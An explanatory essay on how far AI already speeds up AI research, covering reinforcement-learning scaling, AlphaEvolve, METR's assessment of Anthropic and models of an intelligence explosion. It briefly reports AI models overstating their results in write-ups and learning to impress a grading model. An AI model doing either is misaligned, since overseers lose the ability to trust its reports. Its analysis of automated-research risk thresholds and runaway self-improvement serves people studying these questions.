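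Developers also changed several things at once. They used more reinforcement learning, trained models to write out their reasoning, and let them think for longer before answering. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that longer thinking accounts for most of the first reasoning models' gains. In one example, practice made the model somewhat better at a fixed length of reasoning, but the model gained more from becoming able to make good use of about 30 times as much reasoning.

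Ord's point is more about the cost of the gain than its cause, because models needed the training to make good use of the extra thinking time. Practice and longer thinking together probably explain most of the speed-up in mathematics and programming.

### The forecast that the effect would fade

At first, developers used little compute for reasoning training, in which models practice solving problems. In early 2025, Epoch AI noted that o3 had used ten times as much compute for this training as o1, released four months earlier. If that growth continued, reasoning training would use as much compute as the largest training runs within about a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as training compute in general, which was increasing about fourfold a year, and progress might slow.

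Ord explained why total training compute would rise so suddenly. If practice takes 1% as much compute as the initial training, a tenfold increase in practice adds only 9% to the total. The next tenfold increase adds 82%, and the one after that 450%. He thought that in July 2025 xAI's Grok 4 already used similar amounts of compute for practice and initial training. He estimated that increasing practice 10,000-fold improved results only as much as increasing thinking 100-fold. In October 2025 he expected perhaps one more jump in reasoning ability before the gains that took little extra compute ran out.

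Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that the evidence for that estimate was thin. Ord had taken it mainly from OpenAI charts with no numbers on the compute axis, and better training methods can more than double the benefit of extra practice. The amount of thinking needed to reach a given score was also falling quickly. On a hard mathematics test, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million tokens to reach a score that had taken o4-mini 43 million tokens eight months earlier.

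Practice has diminishing returns. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-shaped curve to success rates. The share of the possible improvement achieved is 1/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B), where C is the compute used, C_mid is the compute needed for half of the improvement, and B sets how steep the curve is. With B = 1, raising compute from a tenth of C_mid to C_mid lifts the share from 9% to 50%. Two further tenfold increases lift it to 91% and then 99%.

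But progress on the index didn't slow down after these forecasts. The record rose by 12 points in the eight months to June 2026, a rate of 18 points a year, and Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174 by November. One possible reason is that developers kept adding new kinds of task, each with its own room for improvement. SemiAnalysis also reports that OpenAI had solved problems with its initial training, which gave it another way to improve its models. Outsiders can't tell how much each contributed, so the returns to practice may have fallen while other improvements made up for it.

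### Practice on work that no program can mark

The strongest argument for a jump is that practice on tasks with checkable answers might teach general skills. If solving millions of maths and programming problems also made a model good at managing people, judging research or writing legal arguments, developers could improve almost any ability with tasks that are easy to mark. The supply of useful data would then depend mainly on computing power, as it did for AlphaZero.

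The evidence so far is mixed. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models with 12 to 14 billion parameters on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both got better at maths, but on many other tests one improved while the other got worse. When the researchers added programming problems for one of the models, it got better at programming but not at everything else.

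Cheng and colleagues also asked whether practice creates new abilities or just makes a model use its existing ones more reliably. They compared how many problems each model solved in one attempt with how many it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. Most often, practice raised the first number and lowered the second. The model had become more likely to use a method that usually worked, but less likely to try an unusual one that some problems required.

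There were exceptions. On a planning puzzle that one model had rarely solved, maths practice raised its success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with a single attempt, and from 34% to 51% when it was allowed 1,024 attempts. In a separate comparison, about one in eight of the trained model's answers used an approach that had not appeared in 16 attempts by the original model, though the original might have found it with more attempts. These were short training runs on fairly small models, so they can't rule out wider benefits at the scale of the leading companies.

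AI developers' purchases also suggest that skills don't carry over very well from one kind of task to another. One founder told Barber and Denain that maths tasks were easy to make but helped less with other abilities. Demand was growing for copies of office software in which models practise filing expense reports, editing spreadsheets and updating customer records. If practising maths taught those skills, developers would have little reason to pay for the copies.

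Developers can also have another language model mark a model's work against a list of criteria, which lets them train it on reports and presentations as well as sums. But the model may learn to write whatever impresses the marker, and the marker can't reliably reward good judgement that it doesn't recognise. METR found that models had become better at designing AI tests, which is work of this kind, but the finding doesn't show what caused the improvement.

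The first reasoning models give a rough idea of how large a jump might be if somebody solved this problem. They raised the record on the index by 6.6 points at once, which put them about ten months ahead of the trend for models without reasoning, after subtracting the time since the previous record. The same gain today would be less than six months of progress, because the trend is faster. A jump could be larger in a particular job that models previously had no good way to practise.

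A lasting increase in the pace of progress is more likely than a large jump across all kinds of work. If developers still have to build separate practice environments for each kind of work, the gains will arrive as they finish each set. If one method worked for everything, they could apply it much faster. But reinforcement learning already takes a large share of training compute, so they could no longer scale it up thousands of times at little extra cost, as they did with the first reasoning models.

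## How much AI already speeds up AI research

Reinforcement learning has improved language models most at mathematics and programming, and programming takes up much of the time people spend on AI research. AI companies are therefore among the heaviest users of their own models. According to an OpenAI chart discussed on the forum LessWrong in *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a researcher at the 90th percentile of AI use at OpenAI was using about $7,500 worth of tokens a day by mid-August 2026, if the chart uses customer prices. That was roughly twice as much as five weeks earlier. But heavy use doesn't show how much faster the research goes.

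### Who does each part of the work

A research project at an AI company usually starts with an idea, such as a new way to filter training text. Researchers design small experiments to test it, write the code, run the experiments on some of the company's chips, fix whatever breaks and interpret the results. Somebody then has to decide which of the ideas that work at small scale to include in the next large training run.

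According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic's AI model, Claude, writes over 80% of the code that the company adds to its software, and a typical engineer there now adds eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025. The engineers mostly tell Claude what to write and review the result. On Anthropic's hardest and most loosely specified coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. Nobody outside Anthropic has audited these figures, which the company published days after filing to go public.

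By Anthropic's own count, the share of its research work that Claude does with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. People still make most of the decisions about research directions and what goes into a large model. METR, which studied Anthropic from the inside that autumn, found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. But Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life", which suggested that such contributions could come soon.

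In one of its regular tests, Anthropic has each new model try to make a training program run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. But the test program is small and has plenty of room for improvement. Engineers have already spent years tuning the software for real training runs, so that software has much less room for improvement.

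### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve shows how much AI could improve software that engineers had already tuned. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues explain in *AlphaEvolve* (2025), an engineer starts with a working program, marks the parts that AI may change and writes a second program that scores any new version. AlphaEvolve gives Google's Gemini models some of the best versions so far, with their scores, and the models propose changes. AlphaEvolve then runs and scores each new version and adds promising ones to a database, which supplies the examples for later attempts. The database keeps a variety of approaches so that the search doesn't settle on one too early.

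Google used AlphaEvolve to speed up the training of Gemini itself. Training a neural network consists largely of multiplying huge tables of numbers. These tables are too big for a chip's fastest memory, so the software splits them into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the tables. AlphaEvolve wrote a new rule for choosing the tile size. The engineers developed the rule on half of a collection of real table shapes and tested it on the other half. The rule made this type of multiplication 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

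The two figures differ so much because the multiplication was only a small part of training, about a twentieth of the total time if both figures are right. A 1% saving equals about two days of growth in training compute, if that compute grows fivefold a year.

AlphaEvolve also found a better way to assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovered 0.7% of the company's computing resources on average. It sped up one version of the attention calculation by about 32%. This kind of tuning had taken expert engineers months, and AlphaEvolve reduced it to days of automated experiments. The time saved may matter more than the faster software, because the engineers could work on something else. Novikov and colleagues describe the gains as moderate and say each round of AI improving the next AI takes months.

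AlphaEvolve needs a program that can score each attempt quickly and with little compute. A computer can time a multiplication in moments, but testing whether a new training method improves a large model takes a lot of compute, and a good result at small scale may not hold at a larger one. Researchers can't test thousands of random variations of a training method, so they need good guesses about which ones to try.

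### Tests of original research

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) tested whether AI models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed. Two of the models had never seen the human method, and each could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups also overstated their results, so a company using the models for research would have had to recheck all their work.

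The comparison is harsh in one respect, because Epoch AI chose a human method that had worked, and most ideas people try don't. An average researcher with the same budget might also have achieved only a small part of the gain. The test still shows that these models couldn't reliably match a recent human success. A company would need that reliability before it could leave the search for new methods to AI.

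Two newer models did better but still didn't fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether they could have invented it. Any test of this kind has the same problem, because once people publish a discovery, later models learn about it in training and the testers need a new one.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) avoided the problem by using two research questions whose answers nobody had published. AI agents did all the engineering for both. The people who had originally done the research then judged the results as they would judge a colleague's work, and rejected both. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, and researchers may judge other people's work on their own topic harshly. But as in Epoch AI's results, the agents could build and run the experiments but did not produce research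 that experts would accept.

METR's assessments of models before their release depend heavily on information from the models' developers. In September, METR (2026) assessed how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research. It relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR also had ten working days to run a few tests itself. In one, the model did open-ended research and wrote a report, and another was a low-budget version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

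An AI system can speed up researchers even if it can't do original research alone. If Claude does all the engineering for an idea, a researcher can test several ideas in the time one used to take. To measure this effect, we need to look at the whole laboratory, not just at what AI can do unaided.

### Why researchers misjudge their own speed-up

The simplest way to measure the speedup is to ask researchers how much more they get done. The gains reported at Anthropic have risen quickly. *wunan's Shortform* discusses an early survey of heavy users in which the median answer was a twofold gain and the mean was above threefold. In spring 2026, Anthropic reported a fourfold gain for Claude Mythos Preview. By autumn, staff were informally reporting a gain of about twelvefold, according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

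A trial METR ran in early 2025 is the best-known reason to distrust such answers. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on large software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 tasks they needed to do anyway, and the researchers randomly decided whether AI was allowed on each one.

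The developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20%. They knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to contribute. They accepted fewer than half of the AI's suggestions and spent time checking and correcting the ones they accepted.

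The trial used tools from early 2025, so it doesn't measure how much AI helps now. It does show that experienced developers can be wrong about whether AI speeds them up at all. If researchers overestimated AI's benefit by the same factor, a reported twofold speedup would really be about 1.3-fold.

METR ran a larger trial later in 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (*February 2026 progress report*, 2026). This time AI seemed to speed developers up. Those who had also taken part in the first trial finished tasks in 18% less time with AI, and newcomers in 4% less. Neither result was precise enough to rule out no effect, and the interval for the returning developers ran from 38% less time to 9% more.

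The second trial probably underestimated the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. These were probably the people and tasks that AI helped most. METR decided to redesign the experiment. As AI becomes more useful, it gets harder to find people who will work without it, so the most rigorous way to measure its benefit becomes less reliable.

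Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that an eightfold increase in lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. Even if the code were just as good, productivity would rise less than eightfold, because coding is only part of an engineer's job. If coding takes half the working week and AI makes it eight times as fast, the same work takes 56% as long as before, and the engineer is about 1.8 times as productive. The real effect could be larger if engineers now do useful things that used to take too long to be worth trying. In a note whose title refers to the eightfold figure, METR argues that the gain for Anthropic's researchers is plausibly above twofold.

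People may also mean different things by "four times". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold labour uplift by comparing AI with faster staff. AI provides that uplift if Anthropic would be equally happy for its technical staff to lose all access to AI but do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings, reading and thinking. Redwood Research thinks it very unlikely that Mythos Preview did this much. Survey respondents may instead be thinking of the tasks they use AI for most, or of everything they produce, including things they wouldn't have bothered with before.

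Badly designed surveys add to the uncertainty. METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, which used a staff survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but not with the argument. The survey had too few participants, its answer options were too coarse, and its framing could have influenced the responses. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR has since surveyed 349 technical workers about their use of AI, but a larger sample fixes only some of these problems, because it doesn't correct a mistake that most respondents make.

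### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Measuring how quickly a company's models improve avoids most of these problems. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) mainly used this approach. It is the most detailed outside study so far of how much AI speeds up AI research. METR's team, equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time employees, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the data covered unreleased models, but METR didn't have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems.

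METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, like those in benchmarks. Some news reports omitted that condition. For example, Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago.

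The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025, and Bot Mutiny lists the results:

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

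At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic made almost two years of progress in one year. The low end of the second row would mean the pace had barely changed, so the conclusion depends partly on how the data is analysed.

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's older models were, which would make the company's recent progress look too fast. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. METR also lists slow earlier progress at Anthropic among the reasons its estimate might be too high, since that would make recent progress look unusually fast.

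METR judged that most of the current speed-up, perhaps about 80%, was due to AI. It thought other factors had probably contributed to the change in late 2025, but was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Readers can't check how METR arrived at 80%. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the published assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. This included estimates of algorithmic progress, key measurements from earlier stages of development, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers speed up.

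METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it used Claude for free, mainly to analyse data. Midway through the project, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. One member of METR's team discussed a job with Anthropic during this period and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that criticising the redactions could make companies less willing to give it access in future.

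Before the study, METR's team hadn't expected to find a substantial speed-up, according to Mowshowitz. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. These low expectations make it less likely that METR simply found what it was looking for. They are a reason to take the judgement seriously, though they don't make up for the missing evidence.

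Benchmarks may still give a misleading picture of progress on real work. METR notes that models increasingly score close to the maximum on Anthropic's tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities AI research requires are getting harder to measure. Naam looked at OpenAI's figures for the length of internal tasks that its models could finish in 80% of attempts. Between June and October 2026, that length grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's time horizons implied.

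### The threshold at twice the old pace

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at double the earlier pace of AI progress, so it matters whether the speedup is slightly below or above that. According to Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in its assessment, what Anthropic calls dramatically accelerated progress requires an overall pace twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, with automation a plausible reason for the increase. In the week METR published its assessment, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, but Cotra thinks it had already done so.

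Anthropic's public risk report in August acknowledged a large speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the confidential version's central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But the confidential version also said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

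The two organisations' estimates use slightly different baselines. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic compared the speed of its research with what it would be without AI, while METR's doubling is relative to the past. If hiring or better data had also sped up progress since then, the pace could be twice what it was in the past but less than twice what it would be today without AI.

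METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, and adds that they had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold. That warning is useful only if it comes early, but a speedup estimate with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 is too imprecise to show which month a company passed 2.

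### One step or a steeper slope

A single unusually good model could make progress look faster without any lasting change in its pace. Claude Mythos Preview, from spring 2026, is the obvious candidate. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an article on the blog Forecasting AI Futures, mentions leaked information that Mythos belongs to a new class of models larger than Opus, Anthropic's previous top class. The article argues that if Mythos's training compute was above the trend, its leap in performance may have been temporary, and progress could slow again as compute returns to the trend. The leap may also look bigger than it was if Anthropic optimises its models for its own internal tests.

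A one-time jump can easily look like a faster pace. Suppose a company's models had been gaining 15 points a year on an index. Halfway through the next year, one model puts the company six months ahead of that trend, or 7.5 points, and progress then continues at the old rate. A straight line fitted to evenly spaced models from that year rises by about 26 points. An analyst would conclude that progress had become 1.75 times as fast, although the rate was the same before and after the jump.

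| Months since the start | Points gained with a single step | Points gained with a steeper slope |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 9 | 19 | 20 |
| 12 | 23 | 26 |
| 18 | 30 | 39 |

The two explanations predict nearly the same score after nine months, but their predictions differ by nine points after eighteen months. We need several models from after the step to tell the explanations apart.

The unreleased internal models in METR's graph continued to rise steeply after Mythos. Mowshowitz argues that this rules out the view that Mythos was a single step and progress otherwise kept its old pace, which the public models alone could support. METR's estimate was about 1.9 when it included the newest internal model, while Anthropic had given about 1.7 when it released a recent Haiku model.

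There may have been both a jump in scores and a steeper slope afterwards. dprkay redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos, then a slope 1.63 times as steep, fitted the data quite well. The slope might change only after a delay, because a company needs time to train new models with the help of a better one and researchers need time to learn to use it. With a ten-week delay, the best fit was 1.69 times the old slope. Scores rise by about 29 points a year on METR's trend, compared with about 25 at 1.63 times the old slope. After a year the two forecasts would differ by four or five points, or about two months of progress at the faster pace.

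The unreleased models in METR's graph are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Two of them have the same dates as public models and score within two points of them. dprkay thinks they are different versions of those models, in which case they aren't independent evidence. Opus models have recently improved by about 35 points a year, even faster than the larger Mythos models. This can't last, or Opus would soon overtake Mythos. dprkay suggests that Opus is catching up partly by learning from what Mythos writes, so a leap in the largest models could raise the scores of smaller ones for months afterwards.

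dprkay finds it hard to reconcile a jump at Mythos with METR's confidence that compute didn't cause the speed-up. One possibility is that Anthropic trained Mythos with about as much compute as the trend predicted and trained the later Opus 4.7 and 4.8 with less. Another is that METR only meant that compute hadn't started growing faster, which would leave room for one unusually large model. The graph METR published can't settle this. On balance, the evidence favours a lasting rise in pace together with a jump of uncertain size.

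### Whether AI caused the speed-up

Anthropic's progress may have sped up for reasons that have little to do with AI helping its researchers. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running series of LessWrong comments begun in 2024, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up about twofold, but at different times. OpenAI sped up in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and this accounts for most of the change in the industry's overall trend that year. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Nobody credited AI assistance for OpenAI's speed-up, because AI agents were not good enough then. Anthropic may have received the same benefit from large-scale reasoning training a year later.

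METR's finding about compute doesn't by itself rule this out. Ord's calculations for the first reasoning models show that reinforcement learning can grow tenfold from a low level while adding less than a tenth to total training compute. METR saw how much compute Anthropic used for each kind of training, so it may have been able to test this explanation, but no one else can do so from the published evidence.

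METR says that other factors probably contributed in late 2025, which is partly consistent with nostalgebraist's explanation. The main disagreement is about why progress has stayed fast since then. A one-off benefit from reasoning training should fade, whereas AI that keeps getting better at research should keep speeding up progress. dprkay suspects that Anthropic's progress was about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and has only recently become twice as fast. If so, AI assistance looks like the better explanation, but such a recent change is hard to distinguish from noise.

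Hiring is another possible cause. dprkay notes that of the eleven Anthropic researchers quoted in the published assessment, one named hiring as the biggest factor and another named it as one of the two biggest. A third preferred an explanation that Anthropic replaced with the words "redacted non-AI factor".

The loss that models reach in initial training would help as a measure because it doesn't depend on later reinforcement learning, so more reasoning training can't improve it. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives Anthropic's record of this loss, published a month after OpenAI's. If AI is speeding up research in general, the loss should be falling faster than growth in compute and data alone would explain. But AI might have helped mainly with reinforcement learning, in which case the loss would not reflect most of its contribution.

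METR's 80% implies that AI has less than doubled the pace of progress. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI it would still be 1.2 times as fast as before. AI therefore makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. If we instead use the pace of 1.4 for all developers and credit AI with only half the increase, AI makes progress just under 1.2 times as fast. Both figures are for overall progress, which also depends on computing power, so the researchers' own work must have sped up by more.

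## Whether automated AI research would feed on itself

AI that speeds up AI research leads to better AI, which could then speed up the research again. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces this idea to the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 Good predicted that a machine better than any person at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

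Most people now call the process recursive self-improvement, but they mean different things by it. In a note for METR (2026), the economists Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham point out that some people use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth ever faster, or for research that needs no people. By the loosest definition, it is already happening. Whitfill and Cunningham prefer to ask how strong the feedback is, and whether it could keep progress accelerating without more people or chips.

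Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves AI software, designs better chips, or helps build more chips. The software loop could run fastest, because a company can start using a better model almost immediately, while new chips take years to develop and manufacture.

### A simple model of the loop

In the simplest model, AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. S is software efficiency, or how much AI work each chip can do, and R is all the research done so far. The model assumes that

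S = R^r

where r, the returns to research, is the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research doubles. If r is 1.5, doubling R makes S about 2.8 times as large.

Doubling S lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so research goes twice as fast. But each doubling also takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last, because total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) to double S. The time per doubling therefore changes by a factor of 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1).

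With r = 1.5, each doubling takes 1.59 times as much research as the one before, but about 21% less time. With r = 0.7, it takes 2.69 times as much research and about 35% more time. With r = 1, the extra researchers exactly make up for the extra difficulty, and progress stays steady.

The table assumes that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the recent pace of improvement in training efficiency used in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The paper's authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

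| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 5.4 years | 20 years |
| 1 | The same | 4.5 months | 3.8 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 1.6 months | 2.4 years |
| 1.5 | 21% shorter | 17 days | 1.6 years |
| 1.9 | 28% shorter | 7 days | 1.3 years |

If r stayed above 1 forever, the doublings would become so short that infinitely many would fit into a finite time, about 22 months if r = 1.5. Software cannot become infinitely efficient, so r must eventually fall below 1, but nobody knows how much progress is possible before it does.

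Even with r below 1, full automation could speed up progress a lot at first, because the AI workforce would be enormous. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If that equals a researcher's working day, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ. This calculation assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models. The value of r determines whether the speed-up would then keep growing or fade.

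### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) measures effort by staff numbers at leading AI companies, which have grown about 2.4-fold a year, and uses an efficiency growth rate of about 2.5-fold a year. At those rates, effort doubles 1.24 times a year and efficiency doubles 1.33 times, so r is about 1.07.

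In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made this kind of comparison in a report for Forethought, a research organisation. They found that AI software was probably improving faster than the research effort behind it was growing, with r somewhere between 1 and 4. They concluded that the first AI systems able to do all of AI development might lead to dramatically better ones within months, even without more computing power.

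Chan and colleagues rely mainly on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central values for three subfields of AI range from 1.2 to 1.9. The estimate for language models is 1.89, with a 90% interval from 1.07 to 3.21. The estimate for computer vision is 1.26, with an interval from 0.73 to 2.09. The interval for the third subfield runs from 0.38 to 2.71, so only the language-model interval lies entirely above 1. Tadepalli also lists a separate estimate of 0.83 for computer chess. That is close to 1.2, but because it is below 1, it implies that automated research would not feed on itself.

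These estimates have several weaknesses. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published in each field. Depending on how narrowly the field is defined, this count can leave out people whose work helped or include people whose work didn't. Computing power also grew rapidly over the same period. If some of the progress credited to research was possible only because researchers had more chips, r would be lower once the number of chips stopped growing.

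The estimates also measure savings in training, while the size of an AI workforce depends directly on the cost of running the models. They mostly leave out improvements made after initial training, such as better reasoning or tool use, and including these could raise r. Finally, economists have tested models of this kind in fields that grew by a few per cent a year, so those tests are weak evidence about a research workforce that doubles within months.

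Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at these levels and nothing else got in the way, software progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. That result also depends on λ, which measures how much research speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. Their averaged estimate of λ is 1.40, so doubling the workforce more than doubles the pace. Tadepalli's model and most others cap λ at 1, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. With λ = 1 and the same r of about 1.39, reaching ten times the pace would take just under two years.

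### Experiments need chips

Each research idea has to be tested, which takes experiment compute, and automating AI research doesn't add any chips. The simple model, in which more researchers always means more research, leaves out this limit.

Economists use a number called the elasticity of substitution to describe how easily one input can replace another. Suppose research labour and experiment compute matter equally at first, and a company then gets far more labour but no more chips. Research would speed up by these factors:

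| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | Unlimited |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | Unlimited |

At an elasticity of 0.5, even an infinite number of AI researchers would only double the pace of progress, because they would spend nearly all their time waiting for experiments. If the elasticity were 2, they could largely replace experiments with careful thought.

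Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this number from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They fitted two models and got very different answers. In one, labour and compute can replace each other well, while in the other they hardly can, which Chan and colleagues say would make a software-driven intelligence explosion impossible.

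The two models differ in whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. If they do, better software doesn't remove the shortage of compute. A method that halves the compute needed for a test also lets the company train a more powerful AI system, which then requires larger tests, so the company could run no more of them than before on the same chips.

Scaling laws let developers predict the results of large training runs from small ones, which suggests that many tests can stay small. But the most important innovations that Gundlach and colleagues studied worked better in larger runs, so small tests would have understated their value. Automated researchers might also waste fewer experiments, since in some situations AI systems already predict better than human experts which ideas will work.

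AI companies could help settle this question by reporting how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and running automated researchers, as Chan and colleagues want them to. Without those figures, we can't tell where the effect of a fixed supply of chips would fall between a mild slowdown and a firm limit on how fast research can go.

### Tasks that AI can't do

The simple model also assumes that AI does all the research work. If people still have to do a tenth of it, and doing more of the other work can't make up for that tenth, research can't become more than ten times as fast, however quickly AI does the rest.

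Tadepalli's model therefore separates two kinds of improvement. Efficiency is how much research AI produces on tasks it can already do, with a given amount of computing. Capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all. The simple model merges them, which implies, implausibly in Tadepalli's view, that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

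In Tadepalli's model, progress accelerates for long only if AI both becomes more efficient and learns to do more tasks, with returns above 1 for each kind of improvement. If AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks still left to humans limit progress. If it only learns to do more tasks, the company spreads the same computing power over more work and gains no extra researchers.

The returns for efficiency are 1.07, as calculated above. To estimate the returns for capability, Tadepalli used METR's time horizons and the lengths of 96 of its tasks. If long tasks are as common in AI research as in METR's collection, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. Tadepalli attributed 46% of the growth in time horizons to better software and the rest to more compute, and assumed that research tasks can partly replace each other. The estimated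 returns for capability were 3.45, far above the threshold.

METR's tasks are neater than real research, so AI may be learning to do research more slowly than the calculation assumes. Tadepalli used a doubling time of 131 days, but with the other numbers unchanged, the returns for capability would stay above 1 even if AI's time horizon for real research doubled only every 15 months.

To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli ran the calculation 200,000 times with different plausible inputs. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of the runs, and efficiency had the lower returns in 80%. Tadepalli warns against treating the 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because that figure depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The model also leaves out any shortage of experiment compute, which could only weaken the loop.

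The rate of efficiency improvement is the most useful thing to measure, because published estimates of it differ by a factor of ten. Knowing this rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether the loop sustains itself, while knowing all the other inputs would remove only 24%. The loop never sustained itself in the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency growth, but it did in 85% of runs in the fastest fifth.

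### The time it takes to train a model

Large training runs can take three months or more, so a discovery that requires retraining helps AI do better research only once the retrained system is ready. In the simple model, however, every improvement takes effect immediately. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) examines what happens without this assumption.

Ord calls the time for one trip round the loop the generation time. Suppose the first generation takes a year, the next six months and the next three months. If the time kept halving for ever, infinitely many generations would fit into two years, and capability could grow without limit in that time. But if no generation can take less than a month, at most 24 fit into two years, and capability stays finite however much each one improves on the last.

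It could still improve extremely fast. The table below assumes r = 1.5 and a starting pace at which efficiency would first double in 4.5 months. It compares immediate feedback with a version in which better AI researchers start work only every three months.

| Months | Efficiency with immediate feedback | Efficiency with a new model every three months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 12 | 11 | 5.7 |
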